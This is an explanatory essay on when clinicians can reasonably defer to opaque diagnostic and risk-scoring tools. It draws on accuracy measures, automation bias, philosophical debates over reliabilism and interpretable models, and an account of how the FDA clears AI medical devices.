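# What the track record of opaque clinical algorithms teaches about deferring to unverifiable AI

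## Opaque clinical tools and advice that cannot be checked

An opaque clinical algorithm is a diagnostic or risk-scoring tool whose users cannot see or follow how it reaches its output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. Hospitals and clinics have used such tools for decades to read scans and to estimate a patient's chance of dying or breaking a hip. More recently, clinicians have begun asking language models questions and getting answers in ordinary prose. Medicine therefore has a long record of people acting on machine advice they could not check themselves, and in many of those cases someone later found out whether the advice was right.

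### Three families of tool

Some clinical software reads images, such as photographs of the back of the eye, which it checks for the damage diabetes can cause to the blood vessels of the retina. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning, describes a trial of one such system in 900 people with diabetes. The system gave its result with no specialist reading the same photographs at the clinic.

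Risk scores turn facts about a patient into a probability. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a typical use because early treatment matters. Software in the hospital's record system calculates the risk from age, laboratory values, vital signs and medications, and alerts staff when it crosses a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model works this way, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that it runs in hundreds of US hospitals.

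Language models that answer clinical questions are the newest family of opaque clinical tools. A doctor types in a question, perhaps about which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys, and gets back a few paragraphs with references. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on 950,000 US clinicians who used one such platform, OpenEvidence. They sent it about 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment; diagnosis made up 13.9%. The study counted use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out.

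The first decision aids were much easier to follow. MYCIN, developed in 1974, used if–then statements to recommend treatment for bacterial infections. *Enabling pregnant women and their physicians to make informed medication decisions* notes that such rules suited clinics because they mirrored how clinicians already reasoned. Statistical scores came next. APACHE, which William Knaus and colleagues developed in 1981, converts points for a patient's condition into a probability of death, as *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* recounts. Some later scores became commercial property. Learned models followed, and nobody writes their rules. Developers choose the data and the training method, and an optimisation procedure sets the parameters. Epic's sepsis score made this change between versions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the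 first version as a regression with fixed coefficients and the second as an ensemble of decision trees, trained on each hospital's own data.

### Why a clinician cannot check the advice

One obstacle to checking a clinical tool is secrecy. FRAX, a calculator released in 2008, estimates a patient's chance of a major fracture over the next ten years. *An overview of the use of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX)* lists its inputs as seven yes-or-no items, such as smoking or a parent's hip fracture, plus age, sex, body mass index and, where available, a bone density measurement. But the algorithm that turns these inputs into an estimate is proprietary and its details are not public, according to *An enhanced Fracture Risk Evaluation Model (FREM) using national health data*, which presents a Danish alternative. An owner can end this kind of opacity by publishing the formula, but the obstacle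 is usually money. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits to a simple model that anyone can read.

Rudin distinguishes secrecy from complexity, which can keep a model opaque even after it is published. A deep neural network may have millions of parameters, and reading them all would not tell a doctor why it classified a particular mole as malignant. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* also uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between "training opacity", where experts cannot say how the training data produced the parameters, and "inference opacity", where they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Inference opacity matters more to a clinician treating a patient. The same paper counts technical illiteracy among the sources of opacity,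 so a regression equation may be clear to a statistician but opaque to the nurse who has to act on it.

The remaining reason advice cannot be checked is that sometimes no independent test of the answer exists when the decision has to be made, however the tool works. For example, SAPS, a score for intensive care patients, predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* explains that SAPS needs only data available within an hour of admission to the unit. Its developers published the scoring sheet, so a doctor can redo the sum by hand, but this confirms only the arithmetic and doesn't make the forecast any more certain.

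A tool can have one of these problems without the others. SAPS is public and simple, but its prediction can't be checked on the day of admission. Manufacturers of electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, often keep their interpretation software secret, but a cardiologist can read the same tracing and overrule the printed diagnosis. If a skin-lesion classifier's parameters were published, people could inspect them but couldn't follow how it reached its answer, though a biopsy could still show whether the lesion was cancer. FRAX's formula is secret, and its predictions take ten years to check. A commercial language model can have all three problems when asked which of two treatments will suit a particular patient.

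Checking also takes effort, and how much depends on the task. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis proposed in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI help has improved doctors' performance more in finding tumours and polyps than in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested, but the difference in effort seems real whatever its effect on performance.

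Whether advice can be verified also depends on who receives it. Advice is unverifiable when the person responsible cannot confirm or refute it at the time of decision, so an infectious disease specialist may easily check a paragraph about an antifungal drug that an emergency physician on a night shift cannot. In the OpenEvidence study, according to Nonalgorithmic, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. References help only in part. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language site about medical AI, relays a warning from the editorial that accompanied the study that a citation does not guarantee that the model interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

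Medicine has a great advantage in that researchers can usually check a tool's predictions against later evidence, such as a pathologist's examination of tissue, a blood culture, or a hip fracture in year six. But these checks have limits. One patient's death does not refute a 10% risk forecast, since one in ten such patients should die, so researchers need a large group of forecasts to judge accuracy. Treatment can also change the outcome, and a patient who gets antibiotics after an alert may never develop the predicted sepsis. Doctors also seldom biopsy people whom nobody suspected of being ill, so missed cases can take years to surface, if they surface at all.

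### Degrees of deference

Deference means acting on advice because of its source, without having checked the reasons for it. It can be partial, as when a clinician weighs a tool's output along with everything else. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* treats APACHE and similar scores this way, calling them "merely advisory" and recommending against admitting patients to intensive care on the scores alone. A clinician who follows this recommendation still defers a little if she cannot check the score, because the weight she gives it depends on her opinion of its source.

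A clinician who follows the output by default has gone further, though this may look no different on paper. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether AI systems really "advise" professionals "who then make decisions". It describes a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has taken a chest-pain patient's history, electrocardiogram and blood tests. The next step in her department's guideline is to run the AI system for diagnosis and treatment advice. The decision is formally hers, but it is hard to see what would lead her to depart from the system's answer unless something were glaringly wrong.

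Some clinical systems act alone. The American Medical Association has had to define this carefully because its billing codes describe who does the work. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the scheme, which took effect in 2022. An "assistive" tool detects something and leaves the analysis to the physician, as when software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. An "augmentative" tool produces a clinically meaningful measurement, such as an estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, which the physician still interprets. An "autonomous" tool, such as the retinal reader, draws the conclusion itself. Autonomy has three levels. A system at the lowest level offers options that a physician must put into effect. One at the next level initiates diagnosis or treatment but gives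 an alert or a chance to override. One at the highest level proceeds unless a physician takes the initiative to step in.

These categories describe how much of the work the machine does, and a person may defer to it more or less than the category suggests. A radiologist who examines only the areas the software has marked defers heavily to a tool the billing code classes as assistive.

### How researchers score a tool

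Every measure of accuracy depends on a reference standard, the best available finding of the truth, such as a biopsy result for a suspected breast cancer. These standards can change, which can make a tool's score look better or worse. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, which tested a tool for Dutch general practice on patients from two hospitals, had to use an older definition of sepsis in one group and a newer one in the other.

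Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. The retinal reader in Sánchez's review had a sensitivity of 87.2%, so it missed about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease. Its specificity was 90.7%, so it wrongly flagged about 9 of every 100 patients without it.

Neither figure tells a doctor how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it falls as the condition becomes rarer. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, use the example of a chest X-ray reader for pneumonia with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose it reads 1,000 X-rays in a clinic where 200 patients have pneumonia, and another 1,000 where only 20 do:

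| | 200 of 1,000 have pneumonia | 20 of 1,000 have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 190 | 19 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Healthy and unflagged | 720 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 190 of 270, or 70% | 19 of 117, or 16% |

The software is the same in both columns, but most alarms are real in the first clinic and about five in six are false in the second. Toma and Yusupov write that population-level figures give "no answer for the individual case". That seems too strong, since a 70% chance that a patient's alarm is real is very different from a 16% chance. Their more careful claim is that even a good probability falls short of the certainty that a diagnosis often requires.

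Many tools give a number instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarise their accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a tool scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In 440 patients at one Dutch hospital, a simplified version of the general-practice sepsis model had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it about 80% of the time.

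A tool is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Of those same 440 patients, 163 had sepsis, 1.4 times as many as the simplified model predicted, so its forecasts must have added up to only about 116. The AUC cannot reveal this error because it depends only on the ranking, which would stay the same if every forecast were halved. The AUC also covers all possible thresholds, while a ward uses only one. For that reason, *Transforming sepsis management* calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold where the alert fires.

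All these measures describe groups of patients. Because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, they cannot judge calibration, as Sánchez points out. A doctor may use a badly calibrated score for years without any single case revealing the problem.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

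The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and some patients received blood thinners they did not need. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants whose software gave no alert for a dangerous prescription missed more such errors than people working without software.

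Sources disagree on what counts as an error of commission. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition that includes every case of following incorrect advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* counts only cases in which the clinician already had information that contradicted the advice. The narrower definition is better for advice that nobody can check. The doctor who accepted the false atrial fibrillation diagnosis could have read the tracing. A doctor who acts on a mistaken FRAX figure has nothing comparable to look at, so it would be odd to call her biased. Whether she was right to rely on FRAX depends on what she, or whoever adopted it for her clinic, knew beforehand about its performance.

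Telling clinicians to stay alert does not much help one who cannot inspect a tool's reasons or test its answer. Her decision to follow its advice should rest on evidence about the tool: how often its advice proved right for other patients, how closely those patients resembled hers, and what happened to them when doctors acted on it.

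## Arguments over whether a good track record is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether doctors may act on a tool's answers when their hospital has good evidence that the answers are usually right, but nobody there can explain how the tool reaches them. Some think measured reliability is enough, and that medicine has always worked this way. Others think a doctor also needs reasons she can weigh, or a model whose workings she can follow. The two positions are more similar than they sound, because those who think reliability is enough attach many conditions to that view.

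### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London made an influential case for opaque tools in 2019. He was answering the view that experts must be able to explain their recommendations. Structural engineers can do this, since they understand loads and materials well enough to say why a bridge will stand. Doctors often cannot. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain after decades of use. London's argument goes roughly like this:

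- Medicine understands the causes of disease too poorly for explanations to be a dependable guide to what works.
- Testing can show that something works even when nobody can explain why.
- Preferring a less accurate method because it is easier to understand harms patients.
- Therefore doctors and regulators should judge an opaque tool by tests of its accuracy, and should not insist on an explanation.

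History supports the claim that plausible explanations can be wrong. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would leave less cancer behind, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. They developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group.

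London thinks hospitals should use a tool only for the specific task on which it has been tested. He wants developers to test it on several datasets and then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and he wants hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards. Few tools could have met all these conditions when they went on sale, so his argument supports less deference than "trust whatever works" would.

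London also points out that doctors are opaque. An experienced clinician often can't say what led her to a diagnosis, and the reasons she gives later may not be her actual reasons. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) accepts that human expertise is opaque but argues that the comparison fails in diagnosis, partly because people can question a radiologist and hold her to account. That difference is real, but how much it helps depends on how often questioning a colleague exposes a mistake, which London would presumably want measured too.

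### Computational reliabilism

A more general defence starts from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a tree outside without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version of this theory, "computational reliabilism", to medical AI. Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The argument has two premises:

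- A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
- People can establish that a computer process is reliable without being able to follow its steps.
- Therefore a doctor can be justified in believing the program's dose even though nobody can follow the calculation.

The theory calls its evidence for reliability "reliability indicators". Developers can compare a program's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how they built it. They can also look at how similar programs have succeeded or failed, and ask experts to judge the results.

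Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence. To make an opaque program understandable, developers usually write a second program that describes the first. But someone then has to show that the description is right, and if the second program is opaque too, it raises the same problem. This is a good argument against explanatory software, but it does not apply to a score like SAPS, whose sums a doctor can redo by hand without a second program. Durán and Jongsma also waver on whether transparency is needed. They say their theory does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

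A doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's result must still decide what to do about it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both want to keep the baby safe, and the algorithm's reliability doesn't show which of them is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) opened their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, with this point. They found some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

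Durán (2025) has since argued, in *Beyond transparency*, that a high score may not even justify belief. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán treats as being right about 95% of the time, though an AUC measures ranking. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe from a face that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no data on. He therefore wants evidence that a tool makes scientific sense and has survived outside criticism, as well as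 that it performs well technically.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because Durán himself doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. If it did not, the problem would be a poor test. But the underlying worry is sound, because a tool can have an excellent record at predicting something other than what its users care about.

Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that a single serious error can discredit a program even if it barely changes the average. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors happen when a reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. But after almost any disaster, someone can find a check that nobody ran. It seems better to admit that averages leave something out and to weight errors by the harm they do. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs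 Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) partly supports this approach by arguing that what counts as "reliable" should depend on what is at stake.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to the user and the tool together. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice takes this as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits looks again, so the novice's process is worse even though both see the same output. They add that a responsible user needs some reason to think the process is reliable, and that most users will have to get that reason from an independent certifier. This seems right for medicine, because a doctor who follows an untested tool that happens to be accurate has been lucky.

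When a doctor decides how to use an opaque tool's output, the tool's own accuracy is only part of the evidence, and researchers have to test the doctor and the tool together. A test of an autonomous tool already measures the process that patients will meet. This difference complicates the usual view that a human in the loop makes opacity safer. Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed the debate in 2025, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations.

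### When the doctor and the tool disagree

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens raised a problem that reliability alone does not seem to solve. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) treats it as a possible worst case for the doctor. She is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and an algorithm returns a different disease with similar confidence. If a colleague disagreed with her, they could go through the evidence together, and she could take into account the colleague's training and experience. From the algorithm she gets an answer and a number, and the number may not mean what hers means, since neural networks are often overconfident. The argument, stated briefly, is this:

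- To defer sensibly in a disagreement, a doctor must weigh the other side's reasons or judge how well placed the other side is to know.
- An opaque algorithm gives her no reasons, and its confidence score is a poor guide to how well placed it is.
- Therefore she has no proper basis for deferring to it.

Grote and Berens add that she will be tempted to defer anyway. If she overrules the algorithm and turns out to be wrong, people may blame her for ignoring evidence.

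Their second premise is too strong, because a hospital can find out how reliable an algorithm is by recording how often it is right. But the hospital needs to know how often the algorithm is right when it disagrees with the doctor, which can be much less often than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, the tool is right for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the tool will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. So when they disagree, the tool is right 69% of the time. That is still better than the doctor, but following the tool is not obviously sensible if acting on its mistakes would do more harm than acting on the doctor's.

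The doctor's and the algorithm's mistakes are seldom independent, since a blurred photograph is hard for both, so nobody can work out from their average accuracies how often each is right when they disagree. Someone has to collect the disagreements and find out who was right. The doctor would then have a basis for deciding whom to follow, even though she still couldn't examine the algorithm's reasons. *The Deception of Certainty* questions how often such conflicts arise, which the same count would also show.

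A track record helps less when the doctor knows something unusual about the patient, because she needs to know whether the score already reflects it. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It leaves out how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, though many may not know this. A doctor using a secret sepsis score has the same problem. If her patient has just started a drug that weakens the immune system, she can't tell whether to raise the estimate or whether the score already includes the drug.

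### Models that people can read

Rudin's answer is to avoid opaque models where the stakes are high. Her argument rests on a factual claim that London's leaves out:

- When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or a blood result, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.
- People can find errors in a model they can read, and can combine its output with other information.
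- Therefore people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

She reports that three rules using only age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When she and her colleagues worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped them find problems in the data and make much better predictions. Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

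Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead on images, though she hopes researchers can build in some interpretability there without losing accuracy. So her disagreement with London depends partly on the kind of tool. His charge that a preference for simple models is a "lethal prejudice" applies only where the simple model is less accurate. A hospital could check this for a sepsis score by fitting a simple model to the same records and comparing the two. London's position is much stronger for tools that read scans.

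Some loss of accuracy might be worth accepting to make a tool interpretable. Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, replying in 2023 to the charge that prioritising interpretability is a prejudice, defend interpretability partly because clinicians may prefer it, and an accurate tool helps nobody if doctors ignore it. This argument depends on a prediction about behaviour, though, and doctors have been willing to use tools they can't interpret.

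Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

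London is right about where the error lies, but the case also shows that a good track record can easily hide an error. Further tests on the hospital's records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records did survive more often. Someone who read the model and knew enough medicine to be surprised could have spotted it. Otherwise, only a trial of the actual decision would have found it, and that would have exposed patients to the risk.

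### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers keep the opaque model and try to explain its predictions. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the opaque one's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. If the opaque model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

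Critics object that the explanation offered for an opaque model's prediction describes a different model. Boris Babic and colleagues made this argument in 2021, as reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. The opaque model makes the prediction, while the explanation comes from a readable model that approximates it. The two models can make the same prediction for nearly every patient and still use different information, so the explanation need not reflect what the opaque model computed. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" and warn that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues published a similar critique the same year.

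Rudin gives an example of the mismatch. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model could reproduce many of the scores using race even if COMPAS never used it. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction, leave out even more. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same picture of a dog, and the one supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

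However, she goes too far in saying that nobody can trust the explanations or the model behind them if a tenth of the explanations are wrong. A bad explanation is not evidence that the prediction is bad. If a tool found 95% of tumours in careful tests, that result still holds even if its heat maps are bad.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate how a tool works can still help users understand its behaviour, improve the accuracy of doctors and tools working together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Whether explanations improve accuracy is a question for experiments. The claim about justification is more doubtful. If a heat map leads a radiologist to a spot and she then sees the tumour herself, it doesn't matter whether the map was faithful, because she has her own reason for the diagnosis. If she can't judge the spot, an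 unfaithful map gives her no further reason to believe the tool, but it may make her more confident.

When a doctor cannot check a tool's advice, the useful explanation is probably about the tool's credentials. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, find limits both in appealing to accuracy and in demanding an explanation of every decision, and propose "institutional explanations" instead. A doctor might reasonably ask who tested the tool, on which patients, and why her hospital adopted it, and she can understand the answers without understanding the software.

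### How far the analogy with drugs goes

London's comparison with lithium, which makes opaque software seem ordinary, leaves out several things that make lithium safe to prescribe. Lithium has the same chemistry in every hospital. A psychiatrist can measure its level in the patient's blood, watch the patient's mood over several weeks, and change the dose. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from image-reading software may not discover the error until the disease has progressed.

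Unlike a pill, a model also depends on its surroundings, because its inputs come from the hospital's own scanners, laboratories and record-keeping. If a hospital buys a new scanner or changes when nurses record temperatures, the model receives different data even though its software is the same. The developer may also release a new version, which is more like changing the drug.

Durán gives an extreme example from outside medicine, the European rocket Ariane 5, which failed about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused software that had a good record on Ariane 4, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it.

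Drugs have this problem too, to some extent. An antibiotic's chemistry stays the same while bacteria evolve resistance to it, and doctors treat many patients who are older or sicker than those in the original trials. Medicine copes by monitoring resistance and side effects long after a drug goes on sale. Software and drugs therefore differ only in degree, but that difference is a reason for hospitals to monitor software more closely than most drugs.

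Drugs and clinical software are also often tested differently. Drug trials compare recovery among patients who took the drug and patients who did not. Many studies of clinical software compare its answers with a reference standard, which shows whether the answers were right but not whether patients benefited. The drug analogy supports deferring to an opaque tool only where comparable trials exist. Without them, the tool is more like a drug that looks good in the laboratory, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

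### Which patients the record covers

Every patient belongs to many groups, and a tool may have a different error rate in each. Choosing which group's error rate to apply to a patient is difficult, and philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Suppose a tool that reads chest X-rays is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, or 95%. Of those patients, 900 have never had chest surgery, and the tool is right for 882 of them (98%). The other 100 have had part of a lung removed, and it is right for only 68 of them. If a doctor relies on the overall rate for a patient who has had this operation, she may expect a 5% chance of error when the chance is closer to 32%. The overall rate is accurate, but it comes mostly from patients who have never had chest surgery.

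She could look for a still closer match. Suppose 12 of the 100 surgical patients were also over 80, and the tool was right for 6 of them. Twelve patients are too few to show whether age makes a difference. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but provides less evidence, and no rule picks out the correct group in advance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, concede that good overall figures can hide failures in subgroups, even when those figures describe doctors and tools working together. They count separate results for relevant subgroups as part of the evidence of reliability.

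Durán suggests that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, was reliable only locally. He describes it as successful in the United States, while in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local clinicians thought best. This shows that the system's record in one country was a poor guide to how it would perform in another. It doesn't prove that the system was wrong, since the local doctors may have been wrong or may have had different treatments available.

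Opacity makes it harder to predict which patients a tool will misjudge. This is perhaps the best argument for readable models that a reliabilist, who thinks a good track record is enough to justify trust, could accept. If a score uses six known measurements, a doctor can often guess where it will go wrong. With a neural network, she may not know that lung surgery affects its accuracy until someone has tested it on patients who have had that surgery.

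### Conditions that data can test

Part of the dispute is moral. Professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, and *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) argues that this becomes ethically strained when they cannot realistically question its output. No accuracy figure will settle whether that is fair, or whether doctors owe patients reasons. But London's demand for testing and his critics' objections to averages lead to much the same list of conditions for following a tool that nobody can check:

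- It is accurate for patients from the place and period in which doctors will use it, including the groups most unlike the average patient.
- It is well calibrated for those patients, so that doctors can tell a confident answer from a doubtful one.
- When it disagrees with the doctor, it is right often enough to be worth following, given the harm that each kind of mistake does.
- No readable model performs as well on the same data.
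- In a trial of the actual decision, patients do better when their doctors use it than when they do not.
- These results continue to hold after the software, the patients or the hospital's equipment change.

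## What regulatory clearance does and does not establish

Few doctors could test a tool against these conditions themselves, so they have to rely on someone else to do it. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a medical device, including software that diagnoses illness or recommends treatment. But the FDA has usually asked for evidence that a tool resembles one already on sale, rather than the kind of testing London calls for.

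### What each route asks a maker to prove

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Most AI devices belong to class II, and most of their makers apply for 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that the new device has the same intended use as a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. It must also show that the two share the same technology, or that any differences "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness" (FDA, quoted in IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). The FDA usually decides within 90 days of review. Makers often submit accuracy tests, but the 510(k) route does not require a new clinical study.

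Clearing a device by comparing it with a predicate, a device already on the market, works well when the predicate is good and the change is small. But the predicate may have reached the market through the same kind of comparison, and so may the device before it. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, warn that small risks could add up over several generations of devices, and cite a finding that a third of AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI.

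The risks could add up over successive devices. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90%, and its successor's true sensitivity is 88%. A test on 100 ill patients has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it would probably not reveal the difference. If each of five successors lost two points, sensitivity would fall to 80%, and the newest tool would miss twice as many ill patients as the original. Reviewers might well notice the low figure by then, but comparing the tool only with its predecessor would not alert them.

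A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, its maker can submit a De Novo request. The maker must show that the FDA's general rules for devices, with special rules for this type if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Once the FDA grants the request, later makers can use the device as a predicate.

Premarket approval is for class III devices, and the maker has to supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears that is usually considered the first AI device the FDA authorised, took this route in 1995. Few have followed it. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted the routes for the 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024:

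| Route | Intended for | What the maker must show | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already sold | Substantial equivalence to that device | 877 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 22 |
| Premarket approval | Devices with the highest risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 2 |

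The other two devices were exempt from 510(k). Windecker and colleagues add that a manufacturer may use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

London's comparison between opaque tools and drugs is weakest here, because a company must show that a new drug works, typically in large randomised trials, before selling it in the United States.

### How many devices there are

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, counted 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, the latest authorised on 29 June. The FDA authorised 42 of these devices in the two decades to 2015, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters are for radiology. Audits of earlier versions of the list found that about 97% of the devices had come through the 510(k) pathway.

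The true number is probably higher. According to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and device classifications, so it can miss a device whose maker describes it in other words.

It is hard to find out whether any of these devices contains a language model. IntuitionLabs cites two reviews of the list that found none, but one covers devices up to October 2023 and the other up to December 2024, and the FDA has authorised 516 more since the end of 2024. Lin and colleagues counted two generative devices among those authorised by July 2023, but these may produce images rather than text.

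*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports the recent clearance of software derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The software checks chest X-rays for lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. Because it reads images, its clearance is weak evidence of how the FDA would judge a model that answers a doctor's questions in prose. The FDA plans to look for ways to tag devices that contain language models, and it has asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI (FDA, 2026).

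### What auditors found in the files

The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence after it authorises a device. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for 691 devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023 to see what they disclosed about the makers' studies. They could not find even the study's design in 323 of them. Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported what happened to patients.

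The summaries also often left out accuracy figures a clinic would need. Only 43 gave a positive predictive value, and just 31 described the age, sex or other characteristics of the people in the study. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and those sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160, with a median of 300. After 2021, makers were much more likely to put their test data online (28%, up from 2%) and to report study timing, but less likely to report the results of safety assessments.

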